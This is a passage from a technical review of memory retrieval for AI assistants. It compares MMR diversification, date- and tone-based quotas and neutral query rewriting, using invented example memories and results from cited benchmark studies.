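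Lu and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Principled and Scalable Diversity-Aware Retrieval via Cardinality-Constrained Binary Quadratic Programming*, subtract the similarity between all pairs in the set and optimise the whole set at once. Their method ran 2.4 to 22.9 times as fast as MMR when choosing 25 to 100 passages from about two million, at settings that gave relevance at least half the weight. An assistant that picks six memories from a few hundred candidates has little use for the extra speed. But this kind of method doesn't have to start with the top-ranked entry, so it could return C and leave out A.

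Mehrish and Vascon make the query a fixed member of the set and compute the balance between relevance and variety from the data, so λ needs no tuning. On VisDoMBench, a benchmark of questions about long documents, their system averaged 66.99, which is 37.1 points above the same model without retrieval. That gap mostly reflects the benefit of retrieving anything, so it is weak evidence that diversity helps.

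### MMR in an assistant's memory search

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, applies MMR to stored memories. It keeps notes about the user in text files and searches them by both embeddings and keywords. According to OpenClaw's *Memory search*, the system combines the two relevance scores, then multiplies the result by factors for recency and importance. A dated note loses half its weight every 30 days, but the main memory file does not lose weight with age. MMR then reorders the candidates, and the assistant receives six results by default.

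An older copy of OpenClaw's *Memory configuration reference* lists MMR as an option, off by default, with an adjustable λ that starts at 0.7. At the time, OpenClaw advised users to turn it on if searches kept returning near-identical snippets from different daily notes. MMR is now on by default, and the current edition of the reference gives a fixed λ of 0.7.

OpenClaw compares memories by their words rather than their embeddings, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the total number of distinct words across both. "March presentation went badly" and "April presentation praised" share one word out of six, so their similarity is 0.17, compared with the cosine similarity of 0.88 between entries A and C. OpenClaw's version should therefore penalize C less than MMR with embeddings does, but it should also be worse at detecting when the user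 retells a story in different words.

OpenClaw's *feat(memory): Add MMR re-ranking for search result diversity*, which introduced the feature, also rescales relevance so that the best candidate scores 1 and the worst 0. In a small pool, this can make the penalty too weak to matter. Suppose the six invented entries were the whole pool and their similarities to the message were the relevance scores. B's rescaled relevance would be 0.91 and C's 0.45. Even if B repeated A word for word, it would score 0.7 × 0.91 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.34, while C could score at most 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.32, so B would stay in the top three. A pool of several hundred candidates includes much weaker ones, so the gaps at the top are smaller after rescaling and the penalty has more effect. The same λ can therefore have quite different effects from one search to the next.

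### What MMR costs when nothing repeats

LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building retrieval systems, let developers turn on MMR with one setting but offer no guidance on when to do so. In *Finding the Right Balance*, Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026) tried to provide that guidance by testing on collections of factual questions whose supporting passages are known. For each question, a first search fetched about 100 passages. Every selection method then chose from those same passages, so any difference in the results came from the selection alone.

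The main collection was HotpotQA, which has 7,405 questions that each need two passages from different Wikipedia articles. Each method chose five passages per question from a pool. The main measure was subtopic recall, the percentage of the needed passages in the pool that a method chose, counting copies of the same passage once. A language model, Qwen3.8-27B, then answered the questions using the five passages. The last column of the table shows the percentage of its answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

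| Selection | Average distance between chosen passages | Subtopic recall | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.450 | 78.7 | 50.8 |
| MMR, λ = 0.9 | 0.463 | 78.0 | 50.3 |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 0.505 | 72.8 | 47.6 |
| MMR, λ = 0.5 | 0.574 | 58.6 | 41.6 |
| MMR, λ = 0.3 | 0.630 | 48.1 | 36.4 |
| Greedy DPP | 0.522 | 69.1 | 45.9 |

More variety among the passages went with lower recall and fewer correct answers. One question in the paper shows why. Answering it required the articles on the 1925 Birthday Honours and on George V. Top-k retrieval returned the 1925 honours and four honours lists from other years, but not the article on George V. MMR with λ = 0.5 replaced those four lists with articles on Edward VII, George Champagne, Julius Meinl V and the Marquess of Bath, so it missed George V too.

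MMR caused similar losses on other datasets. With λ = 0.5, nDCG@10 fell from 64.1 to 52.9 on scientific claims and from 41.7 to 29.6 on financial questions. MMR also lowered recall when the first ranking was stronger. When Brouillette and colleagues reordered the HotpotQA pool with a model that processes the question and each passage together, recall@5 was 89.6 without MMR and 84.6 with it.

Better tuning could not have changed much. When the researchers chose the best method and setting separately for every HotpotQA question, with the correct passages known in advance, they improved on top-k retrieval for only 5.8% of the questions and raised average recall by 3.1 points.

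### When repetition makes MMR worthwhile

The researchers then added near-duplicates to the same pools by copying passages and shuffling their sentences, keeping the size of each pool fixed. They measured repetition as the share of all passage pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The table gives subtopic recall for top-k retrieval, MMR with λ = 0.7, and a rule that chooses between the two for each question.

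| Copies added, relative to the pool | Near-duplicate pairs | Top-k | MMR | Per-question rule | Questions where the rule used MMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 78.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 0.7% |
| 5% | 0.12% | 76.7 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 15.5% |
| 10% | 0.30% | 71.1 | 73.0 | 72.9 | 81.0% |
| 25% | 1.2% | 54.5 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 90.0% |
| 100% | 14.7% | 52.6 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 92.9% |

MMR began to outperform top-k retrieval when somewhere between 0.12% and 0.30% of the passage pairs were near-duplicates, or about 6 to 15 of the 4,950 pairs in a pool of 100 passages. Beyond that point, copies of one needed passage filled top-k's five results and left no room for the other needed passage, while MMR's recall hardly changed.

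The small number makes the danger look more common than it probably is. Half the copies came from the passages that the questions needed, and Brouillette and colleagues describe this as a deliberate stress test. They also tested a more natural source of repetition, the overlapping pieces into which many systems cut long texts. With 60-word pieces that overlapped by 75%, recall on HotpotQA was 75.0 for top-k and 76.6 for MMR. On MuSiQue, where questions need two to four passages, recall was 73.2 for top-k and 85.0 for MMR. The researchers tuned λ for these comparisons.

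The effect of MMR also depended on how many passages a question needed. On scientific claims that mostly depend on a single document, tuned MMR never differed significantly from top-k retrieval, however many copies the pool contained, because retrieving duplicates of the right passage does no harm when no other passage is needed.

Copies in the pool also changed which method led to better answers. When there were as many copies as original passages, Qwen3.8-27B answered 41.7% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with top-k retrieval and 47.8% with MMR. In pools without copies, it did better with top-k, at 50.8% to 47.6%. These are single runs, but a smaller, older model showed the same reversal.

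### Turning MMR on for one query at a time

The per-question rule needs to know how many different things a top-k list contains. Brouillette and colleagues use the Vendi score for this. It takes the matrix of similarities between the k results, divides it by k and computes the matrix's eigenvalues *e*, which add up to 1. The score is

T = exp(−Σ *e* log *e*)

T equals k when the results have nothing in common and 1 when they are all copies of one text. The rule uses MMR when T is below *h*, the number of pieces of evidence needed to answer the query, and otherwise keeps the top-k list. For HotpotQA, *h* is 2. When *h* is 1, the rule never uses MMR because T cannot fall below 1. The calculation uses embeddings that the system already has and took about 20 microseconds per query.

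On HotpotQA the rule stayed close to the better of the two methods at every level of repetition. It also worked without retuning for other embedding models and collections when the number of needed passages, *h*, was taken from the benchmark's labels. On clean pools it lowered recall by at most about one point in most of those tests, and by at most two in the rest. A deployed system would have to estimate *h*, and the researchers have not tested the rule with estimates.

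In the invented example, the top-k list A, B and D has a Vendi score of about 1.7. If a good reply needs two distinct memories, the rule would switch to MMR with λ = 0.7 and return A, D and E. This removes the repeat and slightly lowers mean similarity, from 0.807 to 0.767. But *h* is much harder to set for this message than for a trivia question, because there is no labelled answer from which to work out how many memories would help someone who feels useless at work.

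The Vendi score also cannot distinguish a retelling from a contrasting memory. The failed presentation and its retelling count as 1.12 distinct memories, while the failed presentation and the praised one count as 1.25. A system that relied on the score would rank the most helpful pair in the pool only slightly above a duplicate.

### Why studies of diversification disagree

Other researchers have reported clear gains from diversity. DF-RAG uses language models to help pick a level of diversity for each question. According to Brouillette and colleagues, it raised F1 (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) by 4 to 10% over plain retrieval. Vendi-RAG improved accuracy on HotpotQA by up to 4.2%. But two controlled comparisons found no advantage for MMR over top-k retrieval.

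Brouillette and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how much repetition the pools contain. DF-RAG cuts long texts into fixed-length pieces, and Vendi-RAG searches repeatedly and fetches overlapping material each time, so both start with a lot of repetition. The controlled comparisons used collections with little repetition. Vendi-RAG also makes extra calls to a language model, which may account for some of its gain. The repetition explanation fits the injection experiment well, but it is still an interpretation of other people's results, because the researchers did not rerun these systems on less repetitive pools.

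The number of results may also matter. Lu and Sidiropoulos found consistent but modest improvements in answers when they retrieved 25 or more passages for questions with several interpretations or long lists of answers. A few odd choices do little harm among that many passages, but they would do more harm in an assistant with room for only three to six memories.

Whether a memory store is repetitive depends on how the designer builds it. People return to the same events, and a system that stores a message, a conversation summary and an extracted fact may hold one complaint three times. Before deciding on MMR, the designer can count near-duplicate pairs in the candidate pools of real queries. The crossing point found for HotpotQA won't transfer exactly, though, because it varied with the collection and the embedding model.

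The benefit of MMR is less certain for retold stories, because Brouillette and colleagues tested copies that kept the original wording, not paraphrases. Their results on financial questions suggest some caution. The top ten results for those questions amounted to only 3.5 distinct passages by the Vendi score, although no pair in the pool passed the 0.95 threshold. Even so, tuned MMR had no significant advantage until the researchers added copies. A memory store full of similar but separate complaints about work may be more like that collection than like one full of duplicates.

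### Memories on the same subject with the opposite tone

What happens to C in the invented example suggests a general weakness of MMR. Embeddings reflect subject more strongly than tone, so a success often lies close to a failure in the same area of life. Once MMR has chosen the failure, it penalises the success for being similar. This is an inference from the formula and invented numbers. None of the experiments with MMR or DPPs described above labelled texts by tone.

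Other geometric methods would probably share the weakness. Brouillette and colleagues also designed the RNG-Score, a reranker that penalises a candidate when a result closer to the query resembles the candidate more than the query does. The RNG-Score is safer than MMR, since none of its settings fell more than 3.9 points below top-k retrieval, while MMR's worst setting fell 30.6 points below. In the invented pool, its neutral setting still leaves C out, because A is closer to the message than C is, and C resembles A (0.88) more than it resembles the message (0.72).

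The closest thing to a test is ArguAna, a collection in which each query is an argument and the one relevant document is a counter-argument. The two share a subject but take opposite positions, much like A and C. Top-k retrieval scored an nDCG@10 of 38.3, while MMR with λ = 0.5 scored 0.2. Brouillette and colleagues explain that the counter-argument is very close to the query, so any preference for variety discards it.

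MMR always keeps the top-ranked result, so a counter-argument in first place would score 100 for that query. An average of 0.2 means that the counter-argument almost never came first. The top-k score implies that it was still among the first ten for at least 60% of the queries. Some other passage, presumably one even closer to the query's argument, usually took first place, and MMR then removed the counter-argument because it resembled the passages already chosen, just as it removed C.

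The analogy is limited because an opposing position differs from an opposite mood, the result comes from a single run, and 0.5 is a fairly strong setting. A direct test would take pairs of memories about the same subject, one pleasant and one unpleasant, and record how often MMR drops the second memory at different values of λ. It should include OpenClaw's word-overlap version, which might do better because "praised" and "badly" are different words.

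### Variety as a means and as a goal

Brouillette and colleagues count diversity as a benefit only when it leads to better answers. They exclude uses where variety is a goal in itself, such as film or music recommendations, because diversification then improves the score by design. Emotional balance could reasonably be a goal in itself too. A reply that mentions the April presentation may be fairer to the user even if no factual question depends on it. The 5.9 points of recall that MMR with λ = 0.7 lost on clean HotpotQA pools would then have to be weighed against that benefit, and would not alone be a reason to reject the method.

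But MMR gives up relevance for any kind of variety. It ranks a completed course or a request for a slide template above the praised presentation, and if most of the varied entries in the pool are unhappy, it will return a varied list of unhappy memories. To give up relevance only for emotional balance, a system needs information about each entry's tone before it selects.

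## Stratified sampling across time and tone

Stratified sampling uses labels such as date or tone to control what a search returns. The system divides the memory entries into groups, gives each group a number of places in the list, and fills those places with the group's entries most similar to the message. Survey researchers also stratify, so that a small sample contains the right number of people from each region, but they choose at random within each region. Because a memory search picks the most similar entries instead, its list has fixed proportions but is not a fair sample of the user's life.

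Stratified sampling only balances the traits used to define the groups. In the invented example, grouping by date may change nothing, while grouping by tone removes most of the emotional skew. But tone labels are often wrong. No published memory system seems to reserve places this way.

### Equal and proportional shares

Equal allocation gives every group the same number of places, while proportional allocation matches each group's share of the places to its share of a reference set, such as the user's whole history. A group that makes up a fraction *p* of the history should get k × *p* places, which is rarely a whole number. It is common to round every figure down and give the leftover places to the groups with the largest remainders. The table shows this calculation for the invented history, which is 20% negative, 50% neutral and 30% positive.

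| Places (k) | Exact shares (negative, neutral, positive) | Places after rounding | Negative share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4, 1.0, 0.6 | 0, 1, 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.6, 1.5, 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.8, 2.0, 1.2 | 1, 2, 1 | 25% |
| 6 | 1.2, 3.0, 1.8 | 1, 3, 2 | 17% |
| 10 | 2.0, 5.0, 3.0 | 2, 5, 3 | 20% |

With three places in the list, the proportional rule gives the same result as the equal one. With two, it leaves out all negative memories, including the earlier failure that the user's "again" refers to. The two rules differ more as the list gets longer, so the choice of proportions matters much only for longer lists.

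The designer also has to decide whether to apply the shares to the retrieved candidates or to the whole store. The six invented candidates include only one neutral entry, so they could not fill a list with three neutral places. Searching the whole store separately for each group avoids this, but it may bring in entries that have little to do with the message.

### Systems that reserve places by type of memory

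Some memory systems already reserve places for different groups of entries, though they group them by type or subject. *CreaMem* (Sun, Que and colleagues, 2026) keeps a user's habits and preferences in three memories, for life, work and interests, alongside a memory of dated events. A language model chooses which memories to search, and each one chosen contributes the same number of candidates. The system then ranks all the candidates together and keeps the best 20 or 40, so the memories may not have equal shares of the final list.

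On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, CreaMem answered 54.61% correctly, compared with 45.62% for the next-best system. Most of this lead probably comes from storing each experience twice, once as an event and once as a trait. In separate tests with a newer model, keeping only the events lowered accuracy by 9.2 points, while merging the three themed memories into one, with every entry unchanged, lowered it by 2.3 points.

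Sun and colleagues also tried adjusting the shares for each question. This raised accuracy from 55.00% to 55.26%, well within the margin of error, and required more language model calls. Equal shares therefore look like a reasonable default when there are 20 places to fill. Three themed memories worked better than one, two, four or five. This is a reason for caution about combining time and tone, since two periods and three tones already make six groups.

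When the researchers deliberately misfiled 40% of the material, CreaMem's accuracy fell by only 1.23 points. It may tolerate such errors because its event memory holds a second record of each experience, a backup that a tone quota would not have.

*ENGRAM* (Patel and Patel, 2025) reports a much larger benefit from separate stores. The system takes the most similar entries from each of three stores (events, facts and instructions), merges them and keeps 25. It scored 77.55% on LoCoMo, but only 46.56% with everything in one store. Using one store also removed the step that sorts messages by type, so the stored text may have differed too. CreaMem's 2.3 points are a better guide to the effect of grouping alone.

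*PsychoAgent* (2026) comes closer to grouping by emotion. It retrieves the ten most similar factual memories and ten emotionally significant ones. It chooses the emotional memories by fetching 30 similar candidates and keeping the ten with the highest emotional weight. This weight measures how significant a memory is but doesn't distinguish pleasant memories from unpleasant ones, so a distressed user could still get ten intense, unhappy memories.

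### Reserving places by date

Suppose a designer divides the invented entries into two periods and gives two places to January–March and one to April–June. The most similar entries from the first period are A and B, the failed presentation and its retelling. In the second period, D, the criticism of the budget sheet, is more similar than C, the praised presentation (0.76 versus 0.72). The result is A, B and D, the same three negative entries that top-k retrieval returned.

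A limit of one entry per month works better here. It returns A, D and C, which removes the repeat and adds the relevant success. Mean similarity falls from 0.807 to 0.773, and the skew against the history falls from +0.80 to +0.47. But this depends on how the dates happen to fall. If the user had retold the March failure in May, the same rule would return A, B and D again.

Grouping memories by date should help most when a bad period was short, because the remaining retrieval slots then go to memories from better months. It does little for a subject that has been painful all year.

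### Finding the right period or covering many

Most research on time-aware retrieval has a different aim, which is to find the one period that a question is about. Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory*, built a system called TIDER for questions such as what someone had for lunch after returning from Japan. A small language model reads the question and a summary of the user's timeline, decides whether time matters, and predicts one or more date ranges, called windows. The system then scores each entry as

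score = γ × (similarity + 0.3 if the entry falls inside a predicted window)

The factor γ is 1 for entries up to 14 days from the nearest window. Beyond that, it falls by 0.05 per day until it reaches 0.3 at 28 days. If the model marks time as irrelevant, the system uses similarity alone.

TIDER correctly answered 61.52% of 408 questions from LifeBench, a benchmark of simulated one-year histories with about 13,000 entries per user. The next-best system answered 52.70% correctly. TIDER's accuracy was 52.21% without the window bonus and the distance penalty. Its predicted windows covered 93.77% of the dates that held the evidence, so replacing them with the correct windows raised accuracy by only 1.70 points.

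On LoCoMo, TIDER led overall with 78.96% to 75.30%, but on questions about time it scored 71.65%, while a rival, TiMem, scored 77.63%. The windows covered only 76.25% of the relevant dates there. Sheng and colleagues trained the model on other users from LifeBench, so LoCoMo is the better test of how well it transfers.

Favoring memories from the right period can make the results less emotionally balanced. If the model linked "again" to March, A and B would score 1.14 and 1.12, D would fall to 0.23, and the top two results would both be about the failed presentation. TIDER covers several periods when a question requires them, and its largest gain on LifeBench, 14.8 points, came on questions whose evidence lay in separate periods. But a message like the invented one doesn't mention other months, so nothing in it would lead the model to include them.

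In *Temporal Order Matters for Agentic Memory*, Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) use dates to keep neighbouring messages together. Their system, SegTreeMem, stores a conversation as a segment tree. Each message is a leaf, and each node above it summarises an unbroken stretch of conversation, with longer stretches higher up. During a search, a node that matches the question passes part of its score to the nodes above or below it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

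| Benchmark | SegTreeMem (scores passed upward) | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 63.9 (61.8–66.0) | 60.8 (58.6–62.9) |
| LongMemEval-MAB | 64.7 (59.1–69.9) | 56.0 (50.4–61.6) |
| RealMem | 62.1 (59.5–64.5) | 57.9 (55.3–60.4) |

SegTreeMem did best on all three benchmarks, but its lead of 3 to 9 points is smaller than a reader would expect from the "nearly 20%" in the paper's abstract. A shuffling test is stronger evidence that order matters. When the researchers swapped 30% of the turn pairs before building the memory, SegTreeMem's accuracy fell by 10 to 14 points, compared with 2 to 5 points for a tree that grouped messages by similarity.

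Adding context from around a bad memory may bring in more memories from the same bad week. But a segment tree also divides a history into natural periods. Liu and colleagues did not test this, but a designer could take the best entry from each of the tree's main branches, which would cover the user's history more evenly than a search for one period.

### Old facts that look current

Reserving places for earlier periods brings back old entries, some of which are no longer true. A January entry describing the user as unemployed could mislead the model in June.

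Song, Zhuang and Shi (2026), in *TEM*, measured this problem with facts that change, such as where a person lives and works. They wrote 420 questions about the past or present lives of 60 simulated people. One version of their system kept every fact in the order it arrived. Another did the same but added the label "historical" to each fact that a later one had replaced. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right place, job or drink.

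| Model | No labels | "Historical" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.76% | 75.71% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 48.10% | 97.62% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.52% | 91.67% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 55.24% | 96.67% |

The models evidently could not easily tell from order alone which fact was current. Deleting old facts was no solution, because the models then answered at most 8.33% of the questions about previous homes correctly. On LoCoMo, where fewer questions depend on replaced facts, the labels made almost no difference.

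A system that reserves places for memories from different periods should show the date of each memory and mark replaced facts where it can. Feelings are harder to mark this way, because a new address replaces the old one but praise in April does not make a failure in March untrue. Song and colleagues' method also orders facts by when the user mentioned them, so a childhood memory told yesterday would count as new.

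### One place for each tone

Suppose the system reserves one place each for negative, neutral and positive entries. The most similar entries in these groups are the failed presentation (A), the request for a slide template (E) and the praised presentation (C). One third of the list is now negative, so the skew relative to the history falls from +0.80 to +0.13. Mean similarity is 0.753. With λ = 0.5, MMR had a lower mean similarity (0.74) and left a skew of +0.47.

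The relevance scores again depend on what the labeller wanted. Recall rises from 0.5 to 1 for the labeller who wanted both presentations. It falls from 1 to 0.5 for the one who wanted both setbacks, because the quota allows only one negative entry and leaves out D.

This design has a precedent in web search. In 2013, Aktolga and Allan proposed ways to diversify blog search results by their sentiment towards controversial topics, according to *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* (2022). A tone quota for assistant memory is still a proposal, and its effect on real users' histories is unknown.

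The system in *Dynamic Affective Memory Management for Personalized LLM Agents* (Lu and Li, 2025) already stores most of what a quota would need. It records positive, negative and neutral scores for each memory of how a user feels about something. Its search filters memories by the type of thing and the aspect in question, such as a film's acting, and then ranks them by similarity, but it doesn't use the scores to choose memories.

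### When the tone labels are wrong

A quota for emotional tone depends on accurate labels. *MemEmo* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) tested how well five memory systems extract emotions from long simulated conversations, in which each turn had one of 49 emotion labels. The systems correctly identified between 11.27% and 62.29% of the emotions in the shorter version of the test, which had about 2,000 turns per user, and between 9.92% and 55.83% in the longer version.

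The lowest figures probably reflect missing labels more than wrong ones. In the shorter version, Mem0, Letta and MemOS were off by 2.4 to 2.7 points on average when rating the intensity of emotions. The scale runs from 1 to 3, so errors can't average more than 2 unless missing answers count as larger errors. These systems presumably recorded no emotion for many turns. The two best systems, MemoBase and Mirix, still got roughly four in ten wrong.

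Sorting memories into positive, neutral and negative is easier than choosing among 49 emotions, since a system that mistakes sadness for disappointment still gets the tone right. The scores in *MemEmo* also depend heavily on the judge. On a combined measure of emotion extraction, MemoBase scored 0.59 with GPT-4o-mini, 0.51 with human judges and 0.13 with DeepSeek-V3. *MemEmo* therefore shows that memory systems extract emotions unreliably, but it doesn't report an error rate for the three tones.

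Suppose a labeller gets the tone wrong 20% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the other two tones. In the invented history, 30% of entries are positive and 80% of those are labelled correctly, so 24% of all entries are correctly labelled positive. Another 7% are labelled positive but are really negative (2%) or neutral (5%). The probability that an entry labelled positive is truly positive is therefore 0.24 / 0.31, or about 77%. For an entry labelled negative, the equivalent probability is only 67%, because negative entries are less common.

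These averages understate the problem for a distressed message, because the entries most similar to it are mostly negative and the system gives the positive place to the most similar entry labelled positive. If the labeller mistakes B, the retold failure, for a positive memory, B takes the place from C because its similarity is higher (0.82 against 0.72), and the list becomes A, B and E. If errors in the invented pool are independent, a negative memory fills the positive place 27% of the time, or about 14% of the time with a 10% error rate. Errors that swap positive and negative are probably rarer than errors involving neutral, so the true figures may be lower. A designer could also require a high-confidence label before an entry can fill the positive place.

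Mixed emotions are a problem even for a perfect labeller. A user might be proud of finishing a marathon and sad that her father was not there to see it. A single label throws away half of that memory. Lu and Li keep all three scores, but their system treats an even mix as a sign of uncertainty. It measures this with entropy:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of each tone. H is 0 when a memory has only one tone and about 1.58 when all three are equal. The system discards a new observation if H is above 1.4. If the marathon memory were 40% positive, 40% negative and 20% neutral, H would be 1.52 and the system would discard it. This seems the wrong choice for emotional balance, because a memory containing both the achievement and the loss is already balanced. A quota could instead count this memory as 0.4 of a positive place and 0.4 of a negative one.

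### Entries that fill a quota without helping

Entry E, the request for a slide template, is on the list only because one place was reserved for a neutral entry. It is harmless, but it doesn't help the model understand how the user is doing at work. If the history contains no success related to the message, the positive place could go to a holiday or a good meal, and mentioning that might seem dismissive.

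A minimum relevance threshold would prevent some of this. A threshold of 0.71 excludes E. If the system leaves E's place empty, the list is A and C, one failure and one success. If it fills the place with the next most similar entry, B returns and two of the three entries are negative again, so leaving it empty is better here. But thresholds can't be very strict, because the one that prevented all leakage in PersistBench also blocked nearly all the helpful memories.

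A language model could judge relevance instead, but models tend to overestimate it. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, asked three people and five models whether particular facts about a user should affect the reply to a given prompt. The models marked 20–40% more facts as relevant than people did. Training on human judgements reduced the excess. A model that filters quota entries would probably need similar training, since a quota keeps producing borderline cases.

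Some messages need no quota. A question about the name of a sister's dog has one right answer, and reserving places for three tones could only crowd it out. TIDER ignores dates when a question doesn't depend on them, and it still did slightly better than the other systems on such questions. A tone quota could similarly apply only to messages about how the user or their life is going.

A longer list could match the history's proportions more closely and would leave more room for relevant entries beside the reserved ones, but test results suggest that too long a list makes answers less accurate. In the MemEmo tests, increasing the number of retrieved memories from 20 to 50 brought in more of the needed evidence but lowered all five systems' answer accuracy by 0.65 to 1.7 points. CreaMem's accuracy peaked at 30 and fell at 40. A list of 10 to 20 entries would stay below the lengths at which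 accuracy fell, and a list of 10 would match the invented history's proportions exactly.

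## Rewriting the query in neutral language before the search

Unlike a tone quota, which adjusts the search results, neutral rewriting changes the query before the search. A language model uses plain, unemotional words to restate what the user needs from memory, and the system embeds only the restatement. The model that writes the reply still receives the original message, so it can respond to the user's distress and detect signs of danger.

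Neutral rewriting corrects only the skew caused by a message's wording, not by its subject, and wording may account for little of the skew. No published study appears to have tested it on assistant memory. The closest experiments, on mathematics problems, email and factual search, suggest that a rewrite usually preserves the request if done carefully, but can otherwise lose text the user needs.

### How the rewrite works

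A prompt for the rewriting model might read:

> State in neutral words what would be useful to look up in this user's past conversations before answering the message below. Keep names, dates, numbers and events in the user's own words. Leave out insults, exaggeration and expressions of feeling. Do not add facts or answer the message.

The model might rewrite "I ruined the presentation again, I'm useless at this job" as "How the user's presentations at work have gone." The table shows invented similarities for both versions.

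| Entry | Tone | Similarity to the message | Similarity to the restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (March presentation went badly) | negative | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| C (April presentation praised) | positive | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| B (the March failure, retold) | negative | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| E (request for a slide template) | neutral | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| D (criticism of a budget sheet) | negative | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| F (course completed) | positive | 0.62 | 0.50 |

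The search now returns A, C and B. This adds C, the praised presentation, but keeps B, which repeats A, because B is as much about presentations as A is. The skew relative to the user's history falls from +0.80 to +0.47. Mean similarity to the original message falls from 0.807 to 0.793, a smaller drop than with MMR or the tone quota. For the labeller who wanted both presentations, recall and nDCG rise to 1. For the one who wanted both setbacks, recall falls from 1 to 0.5 and nDCG from 0.92 to 0.61, because the search no longer returns D.

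A mild diversity penalty can then remove the repeat. With the original message, MMR dropped C at every setting. With the restatement and λ = 0.7, C ranks second, with a score of 0.289 to E's 0.281. If E resembles C about as much as it resembles A, the final list is A, C and E, the same as with the tone quota. With the restatement and λ = 0.5, MMR still drops C.

D fell so far partly because the restatement leaves out "at this job", which is part of the subject as well as the complaint. A more faithful version would be "The user's presentation went badly again, and they doubt their ability at work." This keeps the subject but also the negative judgement, so the search may return the same failures as before. The rewriting model has to separate the emotion in the message from the request, and removing more of the message involves more guesswork.

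The rewriting prompt in *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tells the model to keep every specific detail and add no assumptions. A second model then accepts the rewrite only if any correct answer to one version would also correctly answer the other. This check suits a question such as "What time is the review?" But "I'm useless at this job" has no correct answer, so messages like it would need another check, perhaps whether the rewrite mentions the same people and events.

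### Neutralising emotional mathematics problems

*TEMPER* provides the best evidence that a model can remove emotion without damaging content. The researchers had a language model rewrite each of 900 arithmetic and science problems in six emotional styles, keeping all the numbers and relationships. The same model then turned each emotional version back into neutral text without seeing the original. Eighteen models tried to solve all the versions. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers without step-by-step prompting.

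| Problems and solvers | Original | Emotional | Neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), 12 open models | 78.6 | 73.5 | 77.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), 6 frontier models | 96.5 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| Science questions (ARC), 12 open models | 82.5 | 76.3 | 81.3 |
| Science questions (ARC), 6 frontier models | 96.3 | 94.2 | 95.9 |

Rewriting the problems in neutral language corrected 70% of the wrong answers that emotional wording had caused. Unemotional paraphrases of similar length changed accuracy by only about one point, in no consistent direction, so the loss of accuracy seems to come from the emotion and not from the rewording. Telling the solver to ignore emotional language, instead of neutralising the problem, helped only two of the eight models tested, made no difference to one and made five worse.

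These gains would not carry over directly to assistant memory, because in *TEMPER* the solver reads the neutral text, whereas here only the search does. The error rate of the rewriting is more useful. Neutralising changed a problem's mathematical content in 2% to 3% of cases, even though the model was trained for the task and the texts were short and full of numbers that a program could check. A vague message about a bad day contains much less that a program could check.

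The researchers also compared how four language models represented the problems internally. Emotional versions were three to four times as far from the original as neutralised ones. If embedding models behave similarly, neutral rewriting should bring an emotional query most of the way back to its calm version. But these four models generate text and are not the kind that memory systems use for search.

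### Emotional requests in an email search

Chen and colleagues tested search with 400 questions about a real email archive, each answered by one known email. They had a model rewrite the questions in several styles, including "charged" versions that sounded frustrated, anxious or rushed, and "calm" ones that were matter-of-fact. Each search covered one person's inbox, with a median of 273 emails, and returned five emails. They compared three kinds of search: BM25, which matches words; SPLADE, which uses a trained model to weight words; and BGE-M3, which compares embeddings, as most memory systems do. They also gave the calm and charged requests to agents that carry out office tasks with software tools.

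The table shows percentage-point changes relative to the original wording, with GPT-5.6 Terra as the answering model. An asterisk marks changes that were statistically significant before any correction for the large number of comparisons.

| Measure | Calm rewrite | Charged rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Right email in the top five, SPLADE | −0.25 | 0.00 |
| Correct answers, SPLADE | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct answers, BM25 | +0.3 | −2.0 |
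| Correct answers, BGE-M3 | −0.3 | −2.8* |
| Office tasks completed (WorkBench) | −1.9 | −8.5* |

With SPLADE, emotional wording did not change how often the search found the right email. With BGE-M3, it lowered answer accuracy by 2.8 points with one answering model and by smaller, non-significant amounts with two others. Some of that loss may come from the search, but answer accuracy alone can't show whether the search missed the email or the model misread the question. The questions also named people, dates and documents, which gave every search much more to match than a message like "I'm useless at this job" would.

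The larger loss on office tasks was in the agent's tool calls, which matched the required ones less closely when the request was emotionally charged. Rewriting the query in neutral language before a memory search would not fix this, because the agent would still read the original request.

The calm rewrites changed the score by only 0.25 points, or about one question in 400. However, the original questions were already calm, so this result shows only that rewriting does little harm to plain questions. Chen and colleagues did not test any remedy for charged questions.

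Rewriting may also help for a reason unrelated to tone. People who are upset often write at length, and a short restatement would remove the padding. In another of the styles the researchers tested, which buried the question in chatter, BM25 found the right email 28 points less often, while SPLADE was hardly affected. Among questions for which BM25 had originally ranked the right email in its top five, it still did so for 95.7% of those with the least padding but only 44.6% of those with the most. Removing padding could therefore help a system like OpenClaw, which searches partly by keywords.

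### How searches react to other changes in wording

Earlier work found larger effects, though for other aspects of style. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) made factual questions less formal, harder to read, more polite or less grammatical, then searched Wikipedia and web passages with two embedding models. The worst result was for informal questions in a collection of web searches, where recall@5 with Contriever, an older model, fell by a relative 40.41%, from 0.25 to about 0.15. Recall with the newer ModernBERT Embed fell by 15.55% on the same questions. Translating questions into Afrikaans and back lowered recall by 19.56% on average, and extra politeness lowered it by 6.48%.

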